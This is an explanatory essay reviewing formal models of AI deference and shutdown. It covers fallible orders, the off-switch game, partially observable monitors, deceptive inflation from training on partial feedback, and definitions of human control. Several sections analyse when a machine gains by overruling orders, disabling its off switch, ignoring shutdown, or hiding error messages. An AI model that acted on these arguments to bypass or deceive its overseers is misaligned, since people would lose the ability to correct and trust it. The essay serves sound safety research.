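Each action has features, which are measurable properties such as its cost or how long it takes. The person's values are a list of weights, one for each feature. An action's reward is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. The weights never change, but each task offers new actions.

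The person is "noisily rational", meaning that she makes mistakes but is more likely to order an action the better it is. The probability that she orders action a is proportional to

exp(R(a)/β)

where R(a) is the action's reward and β sets how error-prone she is. If β is close to zero she always orders the best action, and if it is very large she orders at random. With two actions and a β of 2, she picks the better one 73% of the time if it is worth 2 more than the other, and 99% of the time if it is worth 10 more. The model therefore assumes that people rarely make expensive mistakes, which is optimistic.

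Obedience in this model is the probability that the machine carries out the literal order, regardless of the person's intent. The autonomy advantage is the expected reward from what the machine does minus the expected reward from following the order. A machine that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, so a machine must sometimes disobey to have a positive one. If the advantage is negative, the person would be better off with a machine that always obeyed.

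### Two actions

Suppose there are only two actions, A and B. The right one scores 1 and the wrong one scores 0. The person's orders are right 80% of the time, and before she gives an order, the machine assigns a probability of 0.9 to A being right.

She orders B. The probability that B is right and she ordered correctly is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and the probability that A is right and she made a mistake is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Given her order, the probability that B is right is therefore 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31, so the machine disobeys and does A. It would also do A if she ordered A, so her orders don't affect what it does. Ignoring them earns 0.9 on average, compared with 0.8 for obeying.

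If the machine's starting estimate is wrong and A is right only half the time, the machine still does A every time because its calculation is the same. This earns 0.5, while obeying would still earn 0.8.

| | A is right 90% of the time | A is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Machine always obeys | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Machine acts on its estimate of 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Autonomy advantage | +0.1 | −0.3 |

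When there are two possible actions, the machine should overrule the person only if its confidence in its own choice before receiving her order was higher than her rate of being right. To overrule someone who is right 80% of the time, it must have been more than 80% sure, and that confidence must be justified.

### Why inference can beat obedience

The optimal machine in the model averages the possible weights, given its starting probabilities and every order so far, and takes the action that scores highest on that average. Milli and colleagues prove that this machine never does worse in expectation than a blindly obedient one. This is because it can always follow the order, and it does something else only when it expects to gain by it.

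The expectation uses the machine's own probabilities, so the theorem holds only if those probabilities are correct. The right-hand column of the table doesn't contradict the theorem, because the machine started from a false estimate there.

Another theorem shows that the optimal machine is blindly obedient if and only if the person is perfectly rational. If she never makes a mistake, the action she orders is best under every set of weights the machine still considers possible, so the machine has no reason to do anything else.

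The "only if" part depends on the machine having unlimited time to learn, and it can fail for a single order. A machine with no initial preference between A and B should follow an order from someone who is right 80% of the time, even though she is imperfect. Only her other orders can give it a reason to disobey her. If the same action is right every time and her errors are independent, the majority of her first three orders is right 89.6% of the time, so a machine that follows the majority is right more often than she is.

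In the full model the actions change from task to task but the weights don't, so the machine can use earlier orders to detect later mistakes. After enough orders it learns the weights, and then follows only optimal orders. Its obedience therefore falls as it learns. A more error-prone person eventually gains more from the machine, but has to wait longer because her orders are less informative.

### Following the first order

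Calculating the average weights can take a lot of computation, and the result depends on the starting probabilities. A maximum-likelihood machine avoids both problems by choosing the weights that would make the person's orders most probable.

In the two-action example, an order for B has a probability of 0.8 if B is right and 0.2 if A is right, so this machine does B after one such order. On a single order it earns 0.8 in both columns of the table, giving up 0.1 if the estimate of 0.9 was good and avoiding a loss of 0.3 if it was bad.

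Milli and colleagues prove a general version of this. If some machine that acts on inferred values would follow the person's first order, the maximum-likelihood machine would too. A machine of this kind follows an order only if some set of weights makes the ordered action the best one. Doubling all those weights doubles the action's lead over the others, which makes a noisily rational person more likely to order it. The weights that best explain the order therefore make the ordered action best. The proof needs a cap on the size of the weights, because otherwise the doubling could go on forever. A machine that starts with strong assumptions about the weights may not follow the same order.

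The maximum-likelihood machine also acts the same way however error-prone it assumes the person is, because changing β rescales all the weights without changing the ranking of the actions. The optimal machine's choice depends on that assumption. If it assumed that the person's orders were right 95% of the time instead of 80%, it would put the probability that B is right at 0.68 and obey.

A machine of this kind will never follow certain orders. Suppose a lamp has low, medium and high settings, and brightness is the only feature in the machine's model. High is best if the weight on brightness is positive, and low is best if it is negative. Medium is never the single best setting, so an order for medium is "dominated" and the machine treats it as a mistake.

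### Unstated concerns as missing features

Someone who orders the medium setting may have a good reason. She might want enough light to read by without waking the baby, but the machine has no feature that represents the baby. In this model, a concern that nobody stated or programmed is a missing feature.

Milli and colleagues simulated the effect. In each run they drew ten weights from a standard normal distribution. Each task offered ten actions, with features drawn from the same distribution, and β was 2. They gave maximum-likelihood machines between 1 and 20 features and compared them at the start, after 10 steps and after 100. Machines with fewer than ten features lacked something the person cared about, and those with more than ten had some irrelevant to her.

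A machine whose model was missing features was less obedient than one with the correct model, and its autonomy advantage could become negative. Extra, unneeded features made the machine more obedient, but it still eventually reached the maximum advantage.

For a machine with one feature, only two of the ten actions could be best, the one with the most of that feature and the one with the least, so an order for any of the other eight looks like a mistake. Each extra feature adds another possible reason for an order. With nine or more features, each of the ten actions is best under some set of weights, so no first order looks like a mistake.

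This makes disobedience particularly risky when the original instruction was incomplete. For example, the robot that carries boxes across a room with a vase in it has a model that includes the number of boxes and the time taken, but not the vase. The owner notices the vase and orders the robot to go round by the wall. The robot calculates that the longer route has no benefit, concludes that the order must be an error, and goes straight on. Her order could have made up for what the instruction left out, but the robot rejected it because its model had left out the same thing.

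Milli and colleagues recommend including too many features rather than too few. This is sensible, but a designer can't add a feature for a concern that never occurred to them, for much the same reasons that contracts leave cases open. The simulation also gives every feature the same importance on average. In practice, one missing concern, such as keeping the only backup of a database, could outweigh all the features in the model.

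Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection that machines that defer to people only because they are uncertain about people's preferences will stop deferring once they have learned all they can. This may not matter if the machine has learned the right values, but if its model of those values is missing a feature, it will be confident and wrong. The post gives the comic example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It is uncertain about the colour, but not about whether people want the paperclips. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post about this family of models, gives the milder case of an AI convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream. When she asks for chocolate, the AI may conclude that she is biased against admitting her plain tastes.

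### Testing for missing features

A machine might be able to detect that its model is missing features. Milli and colleagues propose that it first follow every order for a fixed period, which was ten orders in their simulation. For each order, it checks whether a maximum-likelihood machine that had seen only that order would have followed it. If the model has the right features, the answer should nearly always be yes. If the share of yes answers is clearly below one, the machine concludes that features are missing and keeps obeying every order. Otherwise it starts to act on the values it has inferred. In the simulation, this machine did better than the ordinary maximum-likelihood machine when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

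The two-action machine could run a similar check. If A is right 90% of the time, as the machine estimates, and each task is independent, the person should order B 26% of the time, or about five times in 20 tasks. If A is right only half the time, she will order B about ten times. Under the machine's model, the probability of ten or more orders for B is less than 2%, so ten would be good evidence that the model is wrong.

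However, a machine that lacked one of the ten features in the simulation would pass the first-order test, because its other nine can explain any single order. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a worse example. A person chooses repeatedly between a better and a worse action, but a programming error makes the machine register both as the same action. The machine predicts her choices perfectly and passes the test, then takes the worse action every time. If the better action was to shut down, the machine would permanently ignore the order to do so.

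*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) presents a different way to detect missing features. In its example, a person pushes a robot arm to keep a cup close to the table, but the robot has no feature for distance to the table. An ordinary learning robot would attribute the push to a feature it does have and learn the wrong preference. The paper's robot also estimates how well its features can explain the push, however they are weighted. If they explain it poorly, the robot has little confidence in its interpretation and learns little from the push. In an earlier version of the work, *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), this method significantly reduced unintended learning.

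A robot that learns less from a push avoids a wrong lesson, but that doesn't mean it obeys the push, and the person may have to push it again next time. Bobu and colleagues also acknowledge that a robot with a richer model may explain a push fairly well with the wrong features and treat the rest as slight noise. Only many more pushes would reveal the problem. So extra features make a machine more obedient, but they also make it harder to tell that a feature is still missing.

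### Errors elsewhere in the machine

Carey objects more broadly that the theorem in favour of inference requires the machine to have the correct probabilities, and that a programming error can make them wrong in ways no list of features would fix. In his example, a machine chooses between an action worth 1 and a gamble equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which outcome the gamble will have and can warn the machine. But one machine in ten has a plus sign where there should be a minus, so it values the bad outcome at 54 and takes the gamble whatever she says.

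A faulty machine meets a bad gamble in 5% of cases, which lowers its average payoff across all cases by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other 95% of cases can add at most 1.9, which is too little to make up the loss. An order to shut down doesn't help if the machine weighs it like any other order, because the machine still wrongly calculates that going ahead is better. If a separate piece of code enforces the shutdown order, the person can get 1 from every working machine and nothing from the faulty ones, for an average of 0.9.

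Carey therefore argues for a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately from the rest of the system. The module needs far fewer assumptions than a correct model of human values, but it works only if the machine has no incentive to disable or avoid it.

### Orders that teach

Milli and colleagues assume that the person simply orders what she wants done. But someone who knows the machine is learning may act partly to teach it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, describe a robot that watches a person's route to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a person who is just walking is equally likely to use the grass or the pavement, while a person who is teaching the robot always uses the grass.

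Suppose the robot starts undecided and sees her take the pavement. If it assumes that she is just walking, the probability that the grass is forbidden rises to two thirds. If it assumes that she is teaching, it becomes certain that the grass is forbidden, which is unjustified if she was just walking. Milli and Dragan prove that, under fairly general conditions, a robot that mistakes teaching for ordinary behaviour does at least as well as one that mistakes ordinary behaviour for teaching.

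They also tested both kinds of robot on routes that 60 people had chosen in a simple computer game. The literal robot did slightly better even with people who knew that a learner would see their route, though the difference was not statistically significant. They suspect that people vary in how much they teach, and suggest that simpler robots might be better if people find them easier to teach.

Taking people literally has a drawback, however. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot each have one block left to place. One possible shape needs both blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants the first shape, but the robot is 80% confident that she wants the second.

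She puts her block at the side, where it fits both shapes. The robot's confidence in the wrong shape therefore falls only to 67%, and it puts its own block on top. If she had put hers on top, the robot would have put its block at the side and built the same wrong shape. Whenever the robot starts out more than two thirds confident in the wrong shape, she can't correct it in time. A robot that expects her to signal would reason that if she wanted a block on top, she would have put it there herself to make this clear. It would then build the right shape, however confident it had been in the wrong one.

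This result applies to games where the person loses nothing by signalling, and it assumes the person is almost perfectly rational. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the signal-reading robot is more responsive to people even if its model of them is inaccurate. The experiment with real people suggests the opposite, so literal interpretation still looks like the safer default, at least when the person will get another chance to correct the robot.

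Later papers extend this kind of model. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the person's preference differ from round to round, whereas the weights in the 2017 model are fixed. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scales the approach to an assistant that helps people build structures in a Minecraft-based environment without knowing the goal in advance. People rated the assistant nearly as helpful as a human expert. The assistant still needs a model that predicts how people will respond to it, so an error in that model remains a risk.

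### Different aims and unpredictable machines

The 2017 model gives the person and the machine the same reward, so its theorems do not apply to a machine with other aims. Such a machine might disobey whenever it gains by doing so. A monitor who sees only that the machine has refused an order could not tell this refusal from one based on a correct inference or a missing feature.

*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) gives the person and the machine different payoffs. Only the machine can tell which orders are harmful. It gains a point for blocking a harmful order, loses one for blocking a harmless order, and gets nothing for reaching the person's goal. This can lead to a "safety trap", a situation from which no harmless action leads to the goal. The machine can keep earning points there by blocking harmful orders, while the person stays safe but never reaches the goal.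 Hornig and Mirsky argue that the pair will reach the goal if a safe route exists and both play optimally. They assume that the surroundings don't change, and warn that a safety trap would be especially dangerous if the machine sometimes misjudged harm.

The 2017 model also leaves out the value of predictability. In the two-action example, the machine overrules 26% of orders for an average gain of 0.1 per task. If the person has made plans around her order, she may lose something by being overruled even when the machine is right. If she loses more than about 0.38 each time (0.1/0.26), she would be better off with a machine that always obeys. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) recommends that an agent's disobedience match its level of autonomy and its users' expectations, which would at least make the disobedience less surprising.

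The machine in the model also cannot ask a question. When ordered to do B, it does A, which has a 31% chance of being wrong. If it could ask, the rule pL > c implies that it should do so when the cost of asking is less than 0.31. Asking also avoids surprising the person. The robot with the clean laundry could tell its owner that the clothes have just come out of the washer, and she would probably withdraw the order.

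## Models of shutdown when the person knows less than the machine

When the robot tells its owner that the clothes are already clean, it leaves the decision to her. A machine that is trying to help her gains from this only if her answer gives it new information. In early models, the person had all the relevant knowledge. In later ones, the person and the machine each have part of it, which is closer to the position of a clerk reading a payment report.

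### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a machine considering a single action. It can act at once and bypass the person, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off. The machine's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it doesn't know exactly what she values, so it can't be sure that the action is good.

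Suppose the machine's action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting without waiting for her decision is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If she knows whether the action is good or bad and never makes a mistake, she allows it when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

If she makes the wrong choice at a rate e, waiting is worth

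0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

Deferring to her beats acting only when e is below 0.4. Above that, the machine has a positive autonomy advantage, as in the model of fallible orders, and does better to bypass her. If the odds were reversed and the action was probably bad, the threshold would be the same, but above it the machine would switch itself off instead of acting.

The kind of mistake she makes also matters. The testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If a person caught bad actions at that rate and never stopped a good one, waiting would be worth 6 − 4 × 0.864, or about 2.5. That is still more than 2, so even a poor monitor is worth waiting for if she rarely stops good actions and we don't count her time.

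Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a machine never does worse by letting a perfectly rational person decide whether it should act, and does strictly better when it thinks the action could be either good or bad. The incentive to defer shrinks as the machine becomes more confident. A machine that is 99% sure should bypass anyone who errs more than 1% of the time, such as a toddler alone in a self-driving car.

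Several papers have since reworked the game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the other side of the trade-off, in which a machine that is too uncertain keeps asking and is too slow to be useful. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) reduces the problem to the probability that the person acts rationally and the probability that she prefers the action, much as the example above does. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) argues that the machine in the 2017 version never learns the person's preferences. Its own model treats her behaviour as a signal of those preferences.

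The original game assumes that the person knows whether the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note in passing that the person and the machine may have different information, and that a machine missing some key fact might do something the person knows to be disastrous. They don't analyse the opposite case, in which the person is missing the key fact.

### The file-deletion game

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let each side see only part of the situation. In their main example, a person asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant obtains some code for the job, which suits either the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

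| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the old system, while legacy code fails harmlessly on the new one. Not running the code is worth 0.

Suppose the assistant always waits. On version 1.0, the person faces an even chance of +3 or −5, so she stops the code. On version 2.0, she faces an even chance of −1 or +5, so she lets it run. The average payoff over the four combinations is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

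Suppose the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code. When it waits, she makes the same choices as before, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The gain comes entirely from legacy code on version 1.0. That code would have worked, but she was stopping it because she couldn't tell it from code that would crash her computer.

This is the best plan available to them. An assistant that never waited could get only 1/2. So the assistant needs her for the modern code but bypasses her for the rest, even though she is perfectly rational and their aims are identical.

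The assistant could fix this by telling her which code it has. She would then approve only the two good combinations, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2, and the assistant could wait for her every time. Garber and colleagues prove that this works in general if the machine can pass on everything it has observed. That is much harder for an agent that has read 10,000 lines of logs than for one that only has to report which of two kinds of code it has.

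### When one side's information adds nothing

Garber and colleagues call a party's observations redundant if they add nothing to what the other party's observations reveal about the situation. If the machine's observations are redundant, at least one best plan has it always wait, and if the person's are redundant, at least one best plan has the machine never wait.

For any plan the two could follow together, the better-informed party can work out what the other would have contributed and reach the same decision alone, so leaving the decision to that party loses nothing. This holds even if neither side knows everything. The original off-switch game is a special case, because the machine there knows nothing that the person doesn't.

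In the file-deletion game, suppose the assistant could also look up the version number. It could then run the code in exactly the two good cases and get 2. If it waited for the person's approval, and had no way to explain itself, it would get 1.

Under this model, a machine therefore has no reason to wait for a monitor who shares its aims but sees strictly less than it does. If she approves everything, it has no reason to avoid waiting either, since the result is the same. But she then has only formal authority, and the machine has the real authority.

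In this model, the person's own preferences are among the things she observes, so "sees strictly less" has to cover them as well as the facts. Suppose the payroll program can read everything on the clerk's screen, along with the bank records and the staff files. The clerk then has no facts that the program lacks, but she may know whether the office wants to count calendar days or working days for the woman who left, which the program doesn't know. The program therefore has a reason to ask the clerk which rule to use, but not whether the bank records are correct.

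An incomplete instruction thus preserves some of the machine's reason to defer, as long as the person is the best source of the missing information. *The Veto Variable* (2026) draws attention to a condition that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had raised themselves. If the machine can get the same information elsewhere, for example by finding the office's rule in old emails instead of relying on the clerk, it may do better to disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and only then decide.

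### Why more information can mean less waiting

Garber and colleagues show that telling the person more, or the machine less, doesn't necessarily make the machine wait more often, even if it always waits for someone who knows more than it does and never needs to wait for someone who knows less.

In another version of the file game, there are three operating systems and two types of code, all equally likely:

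| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first the person sees only the first digit of the version number. If it is a 1, running the code loses 0.75 on average, so she stops it. If it is a 2, she lets it run. The assistant can't improve on this by acting alone with either type of code, so it always waits, and the average outcome is 6/6 = 1.

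Once she learns to read the full version number, she can stop the code on 1.0, where it loses 2 on average, and allow it on 1.1, where it gains half a point. These decisions are right for type B but wrong for type A, where she stops code worth +1 on 1.0 and approves code worth −2 on 1.1. The assistant therefore does better by running type A without asking and waiting only with type B, which raises the average to 4/3.

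The person is now better informed and gets a better result, but the machine waits half as often. What she learned helps her with one type of code but makes her decisions about the other type worse, because she can't see which type she has.

Taking information away from the machine can have the same effect. An assistant offers to fix the bugs in some software, and may introduce new ones. The programmer is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and there are equally likely to be few, some or many bugs:

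| | Few | Some | Many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

An assistant that can tell all three apart should act alone when there are many bugs, since its help is then always worth having, and wait otherwise. When it waits, novices let it go ahead and experts stop it, and the average payoff is 11/6. Suppose instead that it can't tell "some" from "many". If it waits in both cases, experts stop it even when there are many bugs. If it acts alone in both, it loses 1 when an expert has some bugs but gains 2 when an expert has many. Acting alone is better, so the assistant with less information waits only when there are few bugs, and the average payoff falls to 10/6.

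Both examples hold even if the person never thinks about why the machine has waited. Garber and colleagues also prove the more reassuring result that when the two sides choose the best plan together, giving either of them more information never lowers the payoff. However, the share of decisions the person gets to make can fall. Someone who measured human control by how often a machine asks for approval could therefore mistake an improvement for a loss, or a loss for an improvement.

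### Limited messages

Letting a machine tell the person a little more may make it wait less, although a machine that can tell her everything can always wait. In Garber and colleagues' example, the assistant observes one of three conditions, two of which are rare and high-stakes while the third is common and low-stakes. With no messages, it always waits, for an average payoff of 7.5. With two possible messages, it can tell the person which rare condition it observes and handle the common one without waiting, which raises the average to 9.75. With three messages, it can identify every condition to her, so it always waits again and the average rises to 10.25.

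In the printed example, an assistant with two messages can also get 9.75 by waiting in all three conditions, using one message for a rare condition and the other for everything else. This is a flaw in the example, because the assistant can do equally well without waiting less often. But raising one of the small payoffs by half breaks the tie in favour of acting alone, so the general result still holds.

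Limiting what the person can say may also reduce waiting, but less waiting doesn't always mean that the machine is bypassing the person. In an example with 20 equally likely situations, letting the person send the assistant one bit makes the best possible result achievable. The assistant then waits in 40% of situations and acts without approval in another 20%. Without that bit, it waits in only 20% of situations and switches itself off in the rest, so it never acts without approval.

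Garber and colleagues built these examples to prove that the effects are possible, and they leave open how often the effects arise in practice. The examples show that giving the person monitoring a machine a better screen will not necessarily make the machine defer to her more.

### Training on what people can see

All these results assume that the machine and the person have identical payoffs. Limited observation makes that assumption harder to satisfy, because developers often train models on feedback from people who saw only part of what the model did.

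Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this with the example of an assistant that installs software and can discard its error messages. In an illustration with invented figures, a failed installation is worth −5 to the user and leaving the computer alone is worth 0. When she sees a log with no errors and no sign of an installation, she thinks there is a 90% chance that the assistant left the computer alone and a 10% chance that it failed and hid the error. She therefore rates that log at 0.1 × −5 = −0.5, and she rates a log that shows the failure at −5. Training on her ratings rewards the assistant with 4.5 points more for hiding the error, even though the installation has failed either way.

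A more suspicious user might assume that every empty log hides a failure. The assistant would then gain nothing by hiding errors, but it would get the same −5 if it had sensibly left the computer alone. It would therefore have a reason to show that it had hidden nothing, perhaps by filling the log with detail, even if this made its work somewhat worse.

Lang and colleagues call these two distortions deceptive inflation, in which the person overestimates the result more than she would with the best policy, and overjustification, in which the machine accepts a worse result to stop her underestimating it. They prove that if a given situation always looks the same to the person, any policy produced by such training that isn't truly the best shows at least one of the two. The machine need not intend to deceive her, because the training maximises how good the work looks to her, and hidden faults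 don't affect that.

Developers could try to correct for what the person can't see. If they know exactly what she believes when she sees each log, they can sometimes work out her real values, but more than one set of values may still fit her ratings. In the example, her ratings show only that the empty log is worth −0.5 to her. That fits a value of 0 for leaving the computer alone and −5 for a hidden failure. It also fits −1 and +4, since 0.9 × −1 + 0.1 × 4 = −0.5, and a machine that settled on those values would seek out hidden failures. More ratings of the same log would not help. Lang and colleagues found in small experiments that modelling the person's limited view can improve results, but it is hard to know her beliefs this precisely.

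### When the machine's aims are wrong

A monitor who sees less than the machine becomes useful again if the machine may have the wrong aims. Suppose the assistant in the file-deletion game sees both the code and the version number. With the right aims, it has an expected payoff of 2 when it decides alone. With a sign error in its program, it runs the code in exactly the wrong cases, and its expected payoff is (−5 − 1)/4 = −1.5. If the chance of such an error is q, letting it decide has an expected payoff of 2 − 3.5q. Making it wait for a person who sees only the version number has an expected payoff of 1, assuming the assistant can't influence what she sees. Waiting is better once q exceeds about 29%, or about 7% if a crash scored −50 instead of −5.

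The faulty assistant would not choose to wait, which is why Carey wants separate shutdown code. But if a faulty machine can reach its goal by a route on which the off switch doesn't work, it will take that route.

Carey tries to remove the incentive to avoid shutdown by rewarding the machine for shutting down. A large reward makes it shut down even when it is working properly, so it becomes useless. A reward equal to what it would have received by continuing is better, but small differences then decide what the machine does. It accepts the switch if avoiding it would mean losing any reward, but avoids the switch if doing so brings a slight gain, for example because it can reuse the switch's parts. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which tries to construct goals under which a machine accepts changes to those goals, also starts from a machine that can give up some reward to disable its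 off switch.

This reverses the practical implication of the redundancy result, under which a well-informed machine with the right aims needn't wait for a poorly informed person. The person usually can't verify the aims, and the less she sees of the machine's work, the less her feedback helps to get them right.

### Costly questions, repeated rounds and mistaken people

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, by Freedman and Gleave, relaxes three other assumptions of the off-switch game: that the machine loses nothing by asking, that the game has one round, and that the person is rational.

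If asking has a cost, the rule pL > c applies, and the machine in the opening example should ask an infallible person only when c is below 4. Freedman and Gleave don't regard this as a defect, because a household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be useless. But the machine will sometimes act on an uncertain judgment without giving the person a chance to stop it.

With more than one round, a machine can have a reason to ignore an order to shut down. Freedman and Gleave imagine 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 each time and the other +1. The machine proposes the bad action, and the person tells it to shut down. The machine correctly infers that the action is bad, but shutting down would also end the other 99 rounds, so it stays on and proposes the other action. It misreads the order because the person has no way to reject an action without telling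 it to shut down. If the person can also say "wait", meaning "not that, but stay on", the problem disappears, because an order to shut down then has only one reasonable meaning.

A person's mistakes are a bigger problem over many rounds, because long plans are harder to judge than single actions. A machine that knows she wrongly rejects one good plan in ten may start to override her. Having her approve each small step might make her judgments more reliable, but the burden of asking her grows with the number of steps. Small steps also aren't always easier to judge. Someone asked to approve a file transfer one packet at a time wouldn't know what she was approving.

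Freedman and Gleave find it somewhat reassuring that their machines, when they disobey, mostly pause or look for more information and are unlikely to take the action the person has just rejected. They suggest treating openness to correction as a matter of degree. However, their machines all calculate correctly from true assumptions, and a machine with a sign error has no such tendency to fail safely.

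### Defining control by what the person can know

The models so far ask what a machine would choose. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, ask instead what its behaviour must be like for the person to be in control. They define three conditions:

- Obedience: if the person requests shutdown, the machine shuts down with certainty, along with any other agents it has set up. The condition covers requests that she would never actually make.
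- Vigilance: she requests shutdown whenever, given what she can observe, she would expect to do better with the machine off.
- Caution: shutting down does no harm on average. Without this condition, a machine could make itself so indispensable that nobody would dare to turn it off.

A machine is "shutdown instructable" if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the person is vigilant. It can't ensure this if it deceives her about anything relevant to the decision to shut it down. Carey and Everitt prove that with such a machine, the person's expected outcome is no worse than neutral.

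Vigilance depends on what the person knows, so a poorly informed monitor can still be vigilant, though she may have to stop the machine more often. In the file-deletion game, the person who stops everything on version 1.0 is vigilant, but because she is poorly informed, she stops legacy code unnecessarily.

The plan worth 7/4 is not obedient, because legacy code runs whatever she says. Given what she knows, though, it never gives her a reason to want the machine off. Carey and Everitt call a machine "shutdown aligned" if it shuts down whenever she would need it to, whether or not she asks. This differs from obedience if she changes her mind. Suppose she remembers that the files include her only copy of a contract, and now wants nothing deleted. An obedient assistant would stop, but one following the 7/4 plan would run its legacy code anyway.

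They call a machine that passes this test non-obstructive, meaning that for each possible change in her values and behaviour, she does at least as well as if the machine had shut down. They prove that a machine is non-obstructive for every change that leaves her vigilant if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. A machine that only predicts what she wants, however accurately, has no such guarantee. This is probably the best formal argument for having a machine wait for someone who knows less than it does, because although she gives up some expected payoff, the guarantee still holds when her wishes change.

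To build such a machine, Carey and Everitt offer an algorithm that maximises the task reward subject to the three conditions. But checking vigilance and caution exactly requires knowing the person's true values, and a designer who knew those could build a machine to pursue them directly. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as training the machine to explain the consequences of its plans, but concede that existing methods may not ensure vigilance with certainty.

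### Putting deference ahead of the task

The more recent *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) tries to obtain deference without relying on the machine's uncertainty. It gives the machine five separate scores, for deferring to the person, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The scores' weights differ so much that no gain on the task can make up for failing to defer. The machine therefore always defers, whatever it and the person each know and however often the person makes mistakes.

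In the file-deletion game, this machine would get 1 instead of 7/4 if it could not send messages. If it could describe the code, the score for the task would favour describing it, the score for truth would keep the description truthful, and the result would rise to 2. Always waiting therefore loses little when the machine can explain what it has seen and the person can follow the explanation.

Nayebi also proves that being open to correction and being beneficial are logically independent. A machine may wait for approval from a person who approves harmful actions, and another may do good while ignoring the person. To guarantee a benefit, he has to assume that the person is vigilant and that shutting down is harmless, as Carey and Everitt do. The scores must also be accurate. If the machine learns the scores from data and their errors are small, the chance of a violation stays proportionally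 small. This bound applies only where the errors are small, and Nayebi accepts that the remaining difficulty is whether the training data covers the situations the machine will meet.

Developers can also train for deference directly, by rewarding it and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown. *The Veto Variable* attributes this idea to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The paper calls it plausible that such training could make deference stable, but leaves open whether the deference would hold in situations unlike those in training.

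A machine that always waits also uses up the person's attention, and none of these guarantees accounts for that. *The Oversight Game* (2025) sets aside the problem of learning what she wants and studies when to apply limited human oversight. For the payroll program, that means choosing which 20 of its 100 questions the clerk should see.
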